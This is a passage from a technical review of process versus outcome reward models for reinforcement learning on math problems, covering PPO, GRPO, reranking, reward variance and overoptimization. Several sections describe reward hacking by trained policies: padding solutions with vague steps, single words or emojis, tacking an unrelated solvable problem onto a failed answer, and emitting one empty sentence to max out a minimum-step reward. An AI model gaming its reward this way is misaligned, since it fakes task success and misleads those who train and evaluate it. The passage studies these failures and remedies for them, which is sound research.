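*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) removed the difference in timing between the PRM and ORM rewards by combining the PRM's step scores into a single reward at the end of each solution in its PPO runs. The best PRM reward raised accuracy on GSM8K by a third relative to the starting policy but lowered it on MATH, while the ORM improved MATH and did not help on GSM8K. The policy was OPT-1.3B, a weak model even for its time, and its accuracies were low enough that a few problems can make a large relative difference. The study is more useful as an early sign of how sensitive training is to the aggregation rule than as a comparison of the two rewards. Rewarding a solution for its best step worked best on GSM8K, and rewarding it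 for its average or worst step damaged the policy.

The choice of step labels can matter as much as the choice between a PRM and an ORM. *WizardMath* (2023) compared several PRMs as rewards for training a Mistral-7B policy with PPO. The policy trained with its own PRM scored 1.1 points higher on GSM8K and 2.4 points higher on MATH than the one trained with Math-Shepherd's PRM. It scored 1.8 and 1.9 points higher than the one trained with a PRM based on PRM800K. These gaps are about as large as the one Wang and colleagues found between their PRM and their ORM.

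### Process supervision under GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared the two kinds of supervision within that algorithm. Under outcome supervision, a reward model scores each whole solution, GRPO normalizes the scores within the group, and every piece of text in a solution gets the same advantage. Under process supervision, a PRM scores each step, and GRPO normalizes all the step scores in the group together. The advantage at each step is the sum of the normalized scores from that step to the end:

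$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j \ge t} \frac{r_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Here r is the PRM's score for step j of solution i, and R is the set of all step scores in the group. For example, a group might contain two solutions, A with two steps and B with three. The five scores below have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

| Step | PRM score | Normalized score | Advantage |
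|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 0.9 | +0.81 | +1.62 |
| A, step 2 | 0.9 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| B, step 1 | 0.9 | +0.81 | −1.62 |
| B, step 2 | 0.5 | −0.99 | −2.42 |
| B, step 3 | 0.4 | −1.44 | −1.44 |

Under outcome supervision, if A's overall score were higher, every step of A would get +1 and every step of B would get −1. Process supervision penalizes B most at its second step, where the reasoning starts to go wrong. But it also penalizes B's first step, even though the PRM rated it as highly as A's first step, because the sum includes the poor steps that follow. Step-level rewards alone do not ensure that a good step gets a positive update.

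DeepSeekMath trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy once with outcome supervision and once with process supervision, and the process-supervised version scored higher on two math benchmarks. The paper reports this result only as training curves, so there is no exact margin to compare with those from Math-Shepherd. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because DeepSeekMath built its reward-model data with the Math-Shepherd method.

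Both versions of GRPO beat a policy repeatedly trained on its own correct solutions. That method weights all correct solutions equally and does not penalize wrong ones, so it is a weaker baseline than GRPO with checked answers as the reward. Like Math-Shepherd's, this comparison lacks a reinforcement learning baseline that uses checked answers as the reward.

### Does reranking still help after training?

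A developer with a good PRM could use it to train the policy and then to rerank the policy's answers. In the DeepMind experiment, doing both gave the lowest errors, but the two gains overlapped heavily. ORM reranking alone lowered the fine-tuned model's error from 41.1% to 14.8%, a gain of 26.3 points, and training with the ORM lowered greedy error by 9.9 points. If the gains had added up, doing both would have left an error of 4.9%, but the actual error was 12.7%.

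Training removed a smaller share of errors with reranking than without it. Training with the ORM cut greedy error by 24% and reranked error by 14%, while training with the PRM cut them by 16% and 9%. Comparing shares is fairer than expecting the gains from training and reranking to add up, because reranking leaves fewer errors for training to remove. Training therefore matters most when only one sample per question can be generated.

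The results were different for policies that began from few-shot prompting. Training with the ORM cut their greedy error by 42%, from 54.3% to 31.5%, and their reranked error by 50%, from 27.8% to 13.8%. These policies had much more room to improve, and Uesato and colleagues also retrained their ORM after every round. They kept the ORM fixed for the fine-tuned policies after early tests showed little benefit from retraining.

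Wang and colleagues reported that Mistral-7B scored highest, 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH, when they combined PPO with PRM-weighted voting over 256 samples. Comparing the selection methods before and after PPO shows how much the PRM contributed.

| Selection method | GSM8K before PPO | GSM8K after PPO | MATH before PPO | MATH after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 77.9% | 84.1% | 28.6% | 33.0% |
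| Majority voting | 83.9% | 87.4% | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Best-of-256, ORM | 86.2% | 87.6% | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| Best-of-256, PRM | 87.1% | 88.4% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| PRM-weighted voting | 86.3% | 89.1% | 38.3% | 43.5% |

The greedy figures for MATH come from the full test set, and the others from a 500-problem subset. PPO and plain voting account for most of the final 43.5%, reaching 42.3% without a reward model at test time. On MATH, best-of-256 selection with the PRM beat voting by 2.2 points before PPO but trailed it by 1.2 points afterwards. On GSM8K, its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. The PRM's scores were still of some use after PPO, since PRM-weighted voting beat plain voting on both benchmarks.

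Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was too weak for the improved policy. PPO may instead have taught the policy to write mistakes that this particular PRM misses. The ORM's results favour the first explanation. The ORM was not used to train this policy, yet it also went from beating voting on MATH by 1.3 points to trailing it by 1.0. This evidence is not conclusive, because the ORM and the PRM shared a base model and training solutions and may have missed the same mistakes.

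If the reward model is out of date, retraining it on the new policy's solutions should help. *DeepSeekMath* did this between rounds of GRPO, mixing in 10% of the older data, and the policy improved further, mostly in the first round. The experiment tested the updated reward model only as a training signal, not as a reranker.

Reranking also kept much of its value in later experiments. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models on GSM8K and reranked 96 samples with an ORM. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reranking added 13 points to greedy accuracy before training, 16 after expert iteration, and 14 after PPO with rewards based on checked answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it added 20, 18 and 16 points, respectively. The team trained the ORM on samples from the expert-iteration policy and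 thinks this inflated that policy's reranked scores.

In *WizardMath*, the policy trained with the PRM kept its advantage over the one trained with an ORM after reranking, whether the final answer was chosen by voting, an ORM or a PRM. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, the two trained policies had almost the same error rates after reranking, at 12.9% and 12.7%.

One reason for the overlap is that training and reranking often improve accuracy on the same problems. A reranker can succeed only if at least one of the samples is right, so the highest accuracy it could reach is pass@K, the share of problems with at least one right answer among K samples. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of majority voting but left pass@K unchanged. The policy gave right answers more often on problems it could already solve occasionally, which are also the problems where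 a reranker helps.

Havrilla, Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Expert iteration raised the smaller model's pass@96 from 72% to 80%, but a fine-tuned model that had stopped halfway through training already scored 76%. About half of the apparent gain therefore only restored variety that longer fine-tuning had removed.

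## Why did adding process rewards make training worse?

Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath both reported gains from process rewards, but neither paper trained a policy on checked answers with the same algorithm for comparison. Gao and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 by training a small model with PPO on a verifiable reward, then repeating the training with a PRM's step scores added. The verifiable reward alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the PRM added, accuracy fell to 11.16%, less than half the model's accuracy before any training.

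### The experiment

The policy and both reward models started from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team used only the questions and final answers from MathInstruct, a set of math problems with worked solutions. To get training data for the reward models, they had the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each question and kept the questions that got both right and wrong solutions. For the PRM, they used Math-Shepherd's hard labels, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the completer.

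A right answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score. For a solution with K steps scored r₁ to r_K, the total reward was

$$R = 5c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k - 0.1\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where c is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is the KL penalty. In the ORM run, a single score for the whole solution took the place of the sum. Training lasted up to five epochs, or passes through the questions. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, both with greedy decoding and with answers sampled at random from the policy.

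| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Verifiable reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Verifiable reward + ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Verifiable reward + PRM, after epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Verifiable reward + normalized PRM, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Verifiable reward + normalized PRM, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

The ORM made no difference because it estimates whether the answer is right, which the verifiable reward already determines. The PRM hurt training within one epoch, and Gao and colleagues report the early figure because accuracy fell sharply in later epochs. When they normalized the PRM's scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, the damage came later, but greedy accuracy still dropped from the third epoch on.

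The paper contrasts these results with the strong performance of reward models at selecting answers, but it gives no best-of-N results for its own ORM and PRM. The evidence for that strong performance comes from other teams' experience with similar models. The experiment therefore shows that a PRM built with a standard recipe can ruin training, but not that this PRM was a good reranker.

### Why longer solutions earned more

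The reward adds up the step scores, so it grows with the number of steps. Suppose the PRM gives every step 0.9. A correct solution with five steps gets 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, plus 5 for the correct answer, for a total of 9.5. A wrong solution with 25 steps gets 25 × 0.9 = 22.5. Six extra steps are enough to make up for a wrong answer, since they add 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, more than the 5 lost.

Most of the available reward comes from padding the solution, so training favours whatever makes solutions longer, even if the answer ends up wrong. This happens although a policy could earn both rewards by solving the problem and then padding the solution.

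The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. At a weight of 0.1, it cancels a filler step's reward of 0.9 only when the log probability ratio reaches 9, which means the policy has made the step about 8,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model.

During training, solutions grew longer and had more steps. Gao and colleagues give the example of a solution to a problem about the tenth term of a number sequence. It begins with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which name a task without doing it, and the PRM scored these between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consist of a single word or an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's return was 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, it must have had more than 140 steps.

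Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM fails to identify meaningless repetition as poor, but that explains only part of the problem. The PRM gave the emoji and the single words low scores, but those scores were still positive, so each of these steps added to the return. The high scores for the vague opening steps may have been correct, because this PRM scored reachability, and a step with no content leaves the right answer about as reachable as before. The problem is that the reward credits the same reachability again at every step.

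Normalization doesn't fully remove this incentive. Subtracting the average score makes the reward negative for steps that score below average, so the emoji would now reduce the total reward. Vague steps scored at 0.97 would still be above average and earn a positive reward, which may be why normalization only delayed the collapse.

Wang and colleagues had also used PPO with a PRM reward after every step, and their policies improved even though the formula rewarded longer solutions in the same way. Whether a policy learns to exploit this depends on details such as training length, the strength of the KL penalty and how often the starting model writes filler, so their success doesn't show that the reward was safe.

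### Padding in other experiments

Later work reproduced the problem with other models and other PRMs. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, which mark whether a step is correct, not whether the right answer can still be reached from it. When they summed the PRM's step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even in a run where they also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems. As a remedy, they credited a solution with its lowest step score instead of the sum.

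Averaging the scores stops the reward from growing automatically with length, but padding can still raise the average. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one version of the reward gave 60% of the weight to the PRM's verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps it judged correct. If two of ten steps are wrong, the share is 80%. If the policy splits the correct steps until there are 40 steps in all, the share rises to 95% with both mistakes still there. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter math model, began breaking simple arithmetic into tiny steps. In one example, a solution had 19 steps early in training and 39 later.

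Another version in *ScalePRM* divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which had the opposite effect. The policy put its whole solution into one step, which earned the full reward if the PRM approved it. The policy also exploited a reward based only on the overall verdict. Until the researchers restricted the format, it learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model then gave the whole text full marks, and test accuracy fell almost to zero.

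Repetition also appears outside math. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned a process reward when its critiques resembled human critiques. After long training, it wrote the same critique over and over. Its process reward rose, while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies for excess length by scoring artificial solutions, without training on them. They took a solution to a problem about baseball cards and padded it with nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, copies of a middle step, or copies of the final sentence. Subtracting a penalty for each step still gave much higher returns to the solutions padded in the first two ways, and it also favoured the third once there were enough copies. Dividing the total score by the number of steps failed when the final sentence was repeated. For example,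 if five steps average 0.9 and the final sentence scores 0.98, ten more copies of that sentence raise the average to about 0.95.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues instead proposed two changes to the step rewards, called Clip and Delta, so that padding could not raise the return without limit.

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r^{\text{clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

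With a threshold of η = 0.9, a step scored 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.6 gets −0.3. No step can get a positive reward, so adding steps never raises the total process reward. Filler that scores below the threshold now lowers the total. For example, a one-word step scored 0.12 gets −0.78.

Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

$$r^{\text{delta}}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

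The last step gets no PRM reward because the check of the final answer covers it. To find the return from any earlier step k, add up the rewards from that step onward:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Everything cancels except the step's own score. The return is therefore r_k, plus 5 if the final answer is right, however many steps follow. (The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which is not the case when a training algorithm discounts them.)

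Both changes reverse the order in the earlier example, where every step scores 0.9.

| Step reward | Right answer, 5 steps | Wrong answer, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 9.5 | 22.5 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Delta | 5.9 | 0.9 |

The correct solution now leads by 5 points under either rule, exactly the value of the right answer.

Clip and Delta treat weak steps differently. Suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. Training is guided by the returns, which add up the rewards from each step onward. Under Delta, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, with the largest going to the step just before the bad one. The returns are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so the bad third step still gets much less credit than the two before it. Under Clip with a threshold of 0.9, the rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.6 and −0.2. The returns are −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.2, so the sound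 first step is penalized for the steps after it.

Clip also pushes the policy to write less. Ten steps that each score 0.8 lose 1.0 in total, while five lose only 0.5. Delta neither favors shorter solutions nor discourages padding, because the total stays the same regardless of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues got their best result with greedy decoding by applying Clip first and then Delta. In the four-step example, this gives returns of 0, −0.1, −0.6 and 0, with 5 added to each if the answer is right. For every step except the last, the return then depends on the step's own clipped score and the final result, but not on the scores of later steps.

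### What remained after the repair

The two repairs, Clip and Delta, stopped the collapse. On the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy accuracy reached 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, compared with 30.58% for the verifiable reward alone. Adding the PRM to training therefore gained at most 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems.

The team then trained five stronger models with the combined repair. The paper's main results compare the trained models with the untrained ones, which makes the PRM look more useful than it was. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 6.54 points, but 5.68 of those came from the verifiable reward. The next table shows only what the PRM added to that reward on MATH, in percentage points.

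| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.86 | +1.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | +0.68 | +1.84 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +0.44 | +0.41 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.40 | +1.78 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | −0.42 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.22 | +1.27 | +0.14 |

Gains this small in greedy-decoding accuracy could easily be noise. Gao and colleagues give one figure per setting, without error bars or the number of training runs. The choice of test problems alone gives an accuracy of 31% on 5,000 problems a standard error of about 0.65 points. The standard error of the difference between two policies is about 0.9 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same problems. The largest greedy gain in the table is about as large as the standard error of the difference.

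Training adds its own noise, because two runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different policies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the error from the test sample. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points across three seeds for 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

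The number of runs needed to confirm a gain rises with the square of the standard deviation between seeds and falls with the square of the gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that a gain of two points takes about 99 runs per method to confirm when that standard deviation is five points. If Gao's runs varied as little as the programming ones, confirming a gain of 0.86 points would still take roughly 11 to 22 runs with each reward. That many runs would have been expensive, because one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, and one run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 hours on 64.

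Ordinary tuning can also produce differences of this size. Using only the verifiable reward, Gao and colleagues varied the number of questions and solutions in each batch, and the smallest model's greedy accuracy ranged from 29.00% to 30.66%. For Qwen2-7B, a larger batch added 1.08 points, while the PRM added 0.40. Singh, Chen and colleagues (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026) expected gains on small models to be about as large as the variation between seeds, so they fixed their main comparisons in advance and ran the competing methods on the same seeds.

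The gains in sampled accuracy are more convincing because they average 1.2 points, against 0.4 for greedy decoding, and are positive for all six models. If the PRM had no effect, all six differences would have the same sign only about 3% of the time, although the models are related and so aren't six independent tests. On GSM8K, the sampled gains are smaller, from zero to 0.8 points. Since pass@16 barely changed, the PRM seems to have made the policies more consistent on problems they could already solve, rather than helping them solve many new ones.

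### Training on PRM scores alone

Gao and colleagues kept the verifiable reward in every run, so even a padded solution earned more when its answer was right. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) dropped the verifiable reward and used only a PRM's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024. They tested two published PRMs, using the last step's score as the reward for one and the lowest step score for the other, so neither reward could grow without limit as the solution got longer.

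With Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like good mathematics but were wrong. To measure how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. About 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared. The remaining 57% didn't depend on wording, but it didn't reflect correct answers either.

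With Qwen's PRM, which identifies the first wrong step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only a sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so it gets a high reward when a response is scored by its lowest-scoring step. This minimum rule removes the incentive to pad a solution, but it can reward a policy for omitting the solution.

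AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so accuracy would probably have stayed low under any reward. The experiment is therefore less useful for measuring how much a PRM lowers accuracy than for showing that a PRM's scores can rise to near their maximum without any progress. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) saw a milder form of the same failure on easier problems. When they trained policies on a single score that combined a PRM's step scores, that score rose while the share of right answers stayed flat.

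Step rewards can also do harm when solutions stay the same length. Singh and colleagues estimated the value of each part of a solution by sampling continuations, without a learned PRM, and centred the rewards within each solution. When this reward had a high weight, greedy accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with GRPO with checked answers, even though the solutions were no longer than those in the low-weight runs.

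## Why can a reward model select well and still train badly?

The padding failure came from a formula that rewarded length, but a good reranker can be a poor training reward even without that flaw. Its scores may be in the right order but too close together to train the policy effectively. Training may push the score far higher than selection can, past the point where a higher score means a better solution. Or the policy may start writing solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model fitted to people's preferences gives each response a single score. This theory applies most directly to a PRM when an aggregation rule combines the step scores into one.

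### The order of the scores and the distance between them

Suppose one reward model scores three solutions 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores the same three 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Best-of-3 returns the same solution with either model, but the second model's scores have 1,600 times the variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training depends on this variance.

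They describe a reward model by two quantities. Accuracy is the share of pairs of responses that it ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how far apart its scores are for responses that the policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them.

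A reward model that ranks every pair correctly is the best possible one for best-of-N, because it always returns the best of the N candidates. No real PRM ranks candidates perfectly, however.

Training needs more than a correct order. Let V be the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training problems. Razin and colleagues prove that raising the average reward by any fixed amount takes at least a time proportional to

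$$V^{-1/3}$$

If the two sets of scores above were typical, the minimum time for the first reward model would be about 12 times that for the second, because its advantages are smaller. When all the scores lie between 0.50 and 0.52, no advantage exceeds 0.01, so the gradient is small. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins, and the policy improves slowly. The bound applies to the reward model's own score as well as the true reward. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

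A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while another that misranks almost every pair makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and gets the order of the rest wrong. It works as a training reward because every update moves the policy towards that response, but as a reranker it would return the worst candidate whenever that response was missing from the sample.

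This theorem assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, which is much simpler than a neural network. The guaranteed training time for the inaccurate model is also inversely proportional to the starting probability of the good response. A language model gives any particular long solution a tiny probability, so "quickly" could still mean far too slowly to be useful. The theorem shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast training, but it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models.

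Reward variance also depends on the policy. A PRM may separate good and bad solutions on a benchmark but give almost the same score to everything a particular policy writes. The same PRM can therefore be a useful reward for one policy and a poor one for another.

### Experiments with accurate and inaccurate reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on general instructions instead of math. They used a strong reward model's score as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of responses to each prompt correct. The table shows some of these models, with accuracy measured on each source of responses.

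| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO. This algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward but does not divide by the group's spread. Training on the perfect ranker with shrunken scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs, the learned reward models lost this advantage because the true reward levelled off sooner with them and sometimes fell.

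Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations rest on only six points, one of them a model built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. In four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy, variance correlated at only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in true reward. It correlated more strongly, at 0.66 to 0.94, with the rise in the training score. High variance makes the training score climb, but whether the responses improve depends on what that score measures.

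A second experiment, with four published reward models, supports the same point. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own responses. Training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RM-Gemma-2B raised the model's own score by 0.47, the largest gain of the four, but raised the true reward by 0.11, the smallest gain. Three small policies each had a different best reward model, although for one policy the top two were too close to separate.

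### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 both become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the 1,600-fold difference in variance disappears. It would also mostly undo the shrinking in the experiment above, because it divides by each prompt's own standard deviation. Razin and colleagues instead normalized each reward model with one mean and one standard deviation for all prompts, which preserved the shrinking. They used GRPO only to repeat the experiment with published reward models, where the best one again depended on the policy. Their central example of an accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly is therefore evidence about algorithms without per-prompt division, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO.

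Dividing by the standard deviation also causes problems. Suppose the PRM's scores contain random errors of about 0.01. These hardly matter when the scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but they can reverse the order of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. GRPO then makes a full-sized update in the wrong direction, where an algorithm without the division would make a tiny one. GRPO's gradient estimate also contains error because it is based on a limited number of samples. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the smallest possible mean squared error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance. The second set of scores has 1,600 times less variance than the first, so its minimum error is 1,600 times as large.

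*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes this in a system that rewrites text for search. When all the samples in a group had essentially the same reward, the remaining sampling noise had a variance of about 0.00001, and GRPO scaled that variance up to 1. Training improved substantially when the researchers dropped the division and kept the subtraction. But Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that dividing prompt by prompt helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math, though it made no clear difference at 7 billion. Ge's theory predicts a benefit only when the variance differs a lot between prompts.

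In practice, GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the scores differ by much less than that constant, the advantages shrink towards zero again, as the formula in *RC-GRPO* (2026) implies.

Division also leaves the relative gaps between a group's scores unchanged. In the earlier example, the PRM gave two right solutions 0.99 and 0.02 and a wrong one 0.01. GRPO turns these scores into +1.41, −0.70 and −0.72, so it pushes down the second right solution almost as hard as the wrong one. The size of the update also depends on how the scores are distributed. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's gradient tends to be largest when half of the samples are right. In a group of 16, the positive advantages add up to 8 when eight samples are right but only 3.9 when one is.

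### How far selection and training can move the output

Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was, because the response must first turn up among the N samples. This limits the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

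$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of N samples shifts the output distribution away from the generator's by a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. This limit is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 6.53 nats for the 1,860 samples that Lightman and colleagues used. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high when the generator has few distinct outputs. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is close when each response is rare, which is usually true of long solutions.

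Best-of-16 can make a solution at most 16 times as likely. Training has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. The KL penalty adds a limit, but it can be much looser. In the padding experiment, it let a filler step become about 8,000 times as likely.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the danger to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β:

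$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a PRM gives a flawed step 0.9 and a sound one 0.5, and the two were equally likely before training. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the flawed step e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the sound one. If the PRM had given the flawed step 0.6, the ratio would be only 2.7. Agrawal and colleagues overstate the similarity when they write that the same dependence governs best-of-N. Raising the flawed step's score from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change which of these two steps is selected, because the flawed one already scored higher.

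### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of responses. They then raised the proxy score with either best-of-N or PPO and recorded the gold score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, which they call overoptimization.

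With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two curves and depend on the size and training data of the proxy. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The team proposed the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

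Reranking seldom uses enough samples to overoptimize much. Suppose, with made-up constants, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-N curve. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The score would return to its starting level at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples. A training run can pass the peak of its own curve just by continuing. Reranking can also overoptimize in practice, and the small drop in the ORM's accuracy on Lightman and colleagues' easiest problems may be an example.

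The same experiments are evidence against the idea that training fails because it uses more KL divergence. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach a given gold score, and it also used more before that score began to fall. Some changes to a policy, such as a different writing style, add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore advise against using KL to compare the two methods. PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. PPO's gold score was lower at first but peaked higher than best-of-N's.

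An explicit KL penalty didn't help much in their runs either. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, without raising the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

Later work supports the general shape and adds a limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The fitting error was half that of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. For normally distributed true rewards, they prove that the gain is at most about

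$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can first grow with the square root of K, as in the 2022 experiments. Once K passes log(pM), moving the policy further can't raise the ceiling on the gain. More data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only 40%.

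In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. They tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples and an idealized version of KL-penalized training that reweights samples from the starting policy. They leave actual policy training to future work, so the revised law is so far better established for selection than for training.

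### Scoring solutions the reward model has never seen

Random errors in the scores can't by themselves explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings on average 0.8 points of true reward. The true reward then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute most of the decline to a change in the responses. As the policy improves its score, its responses become less like the reward model's training data, and the link between score and quality weakens. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

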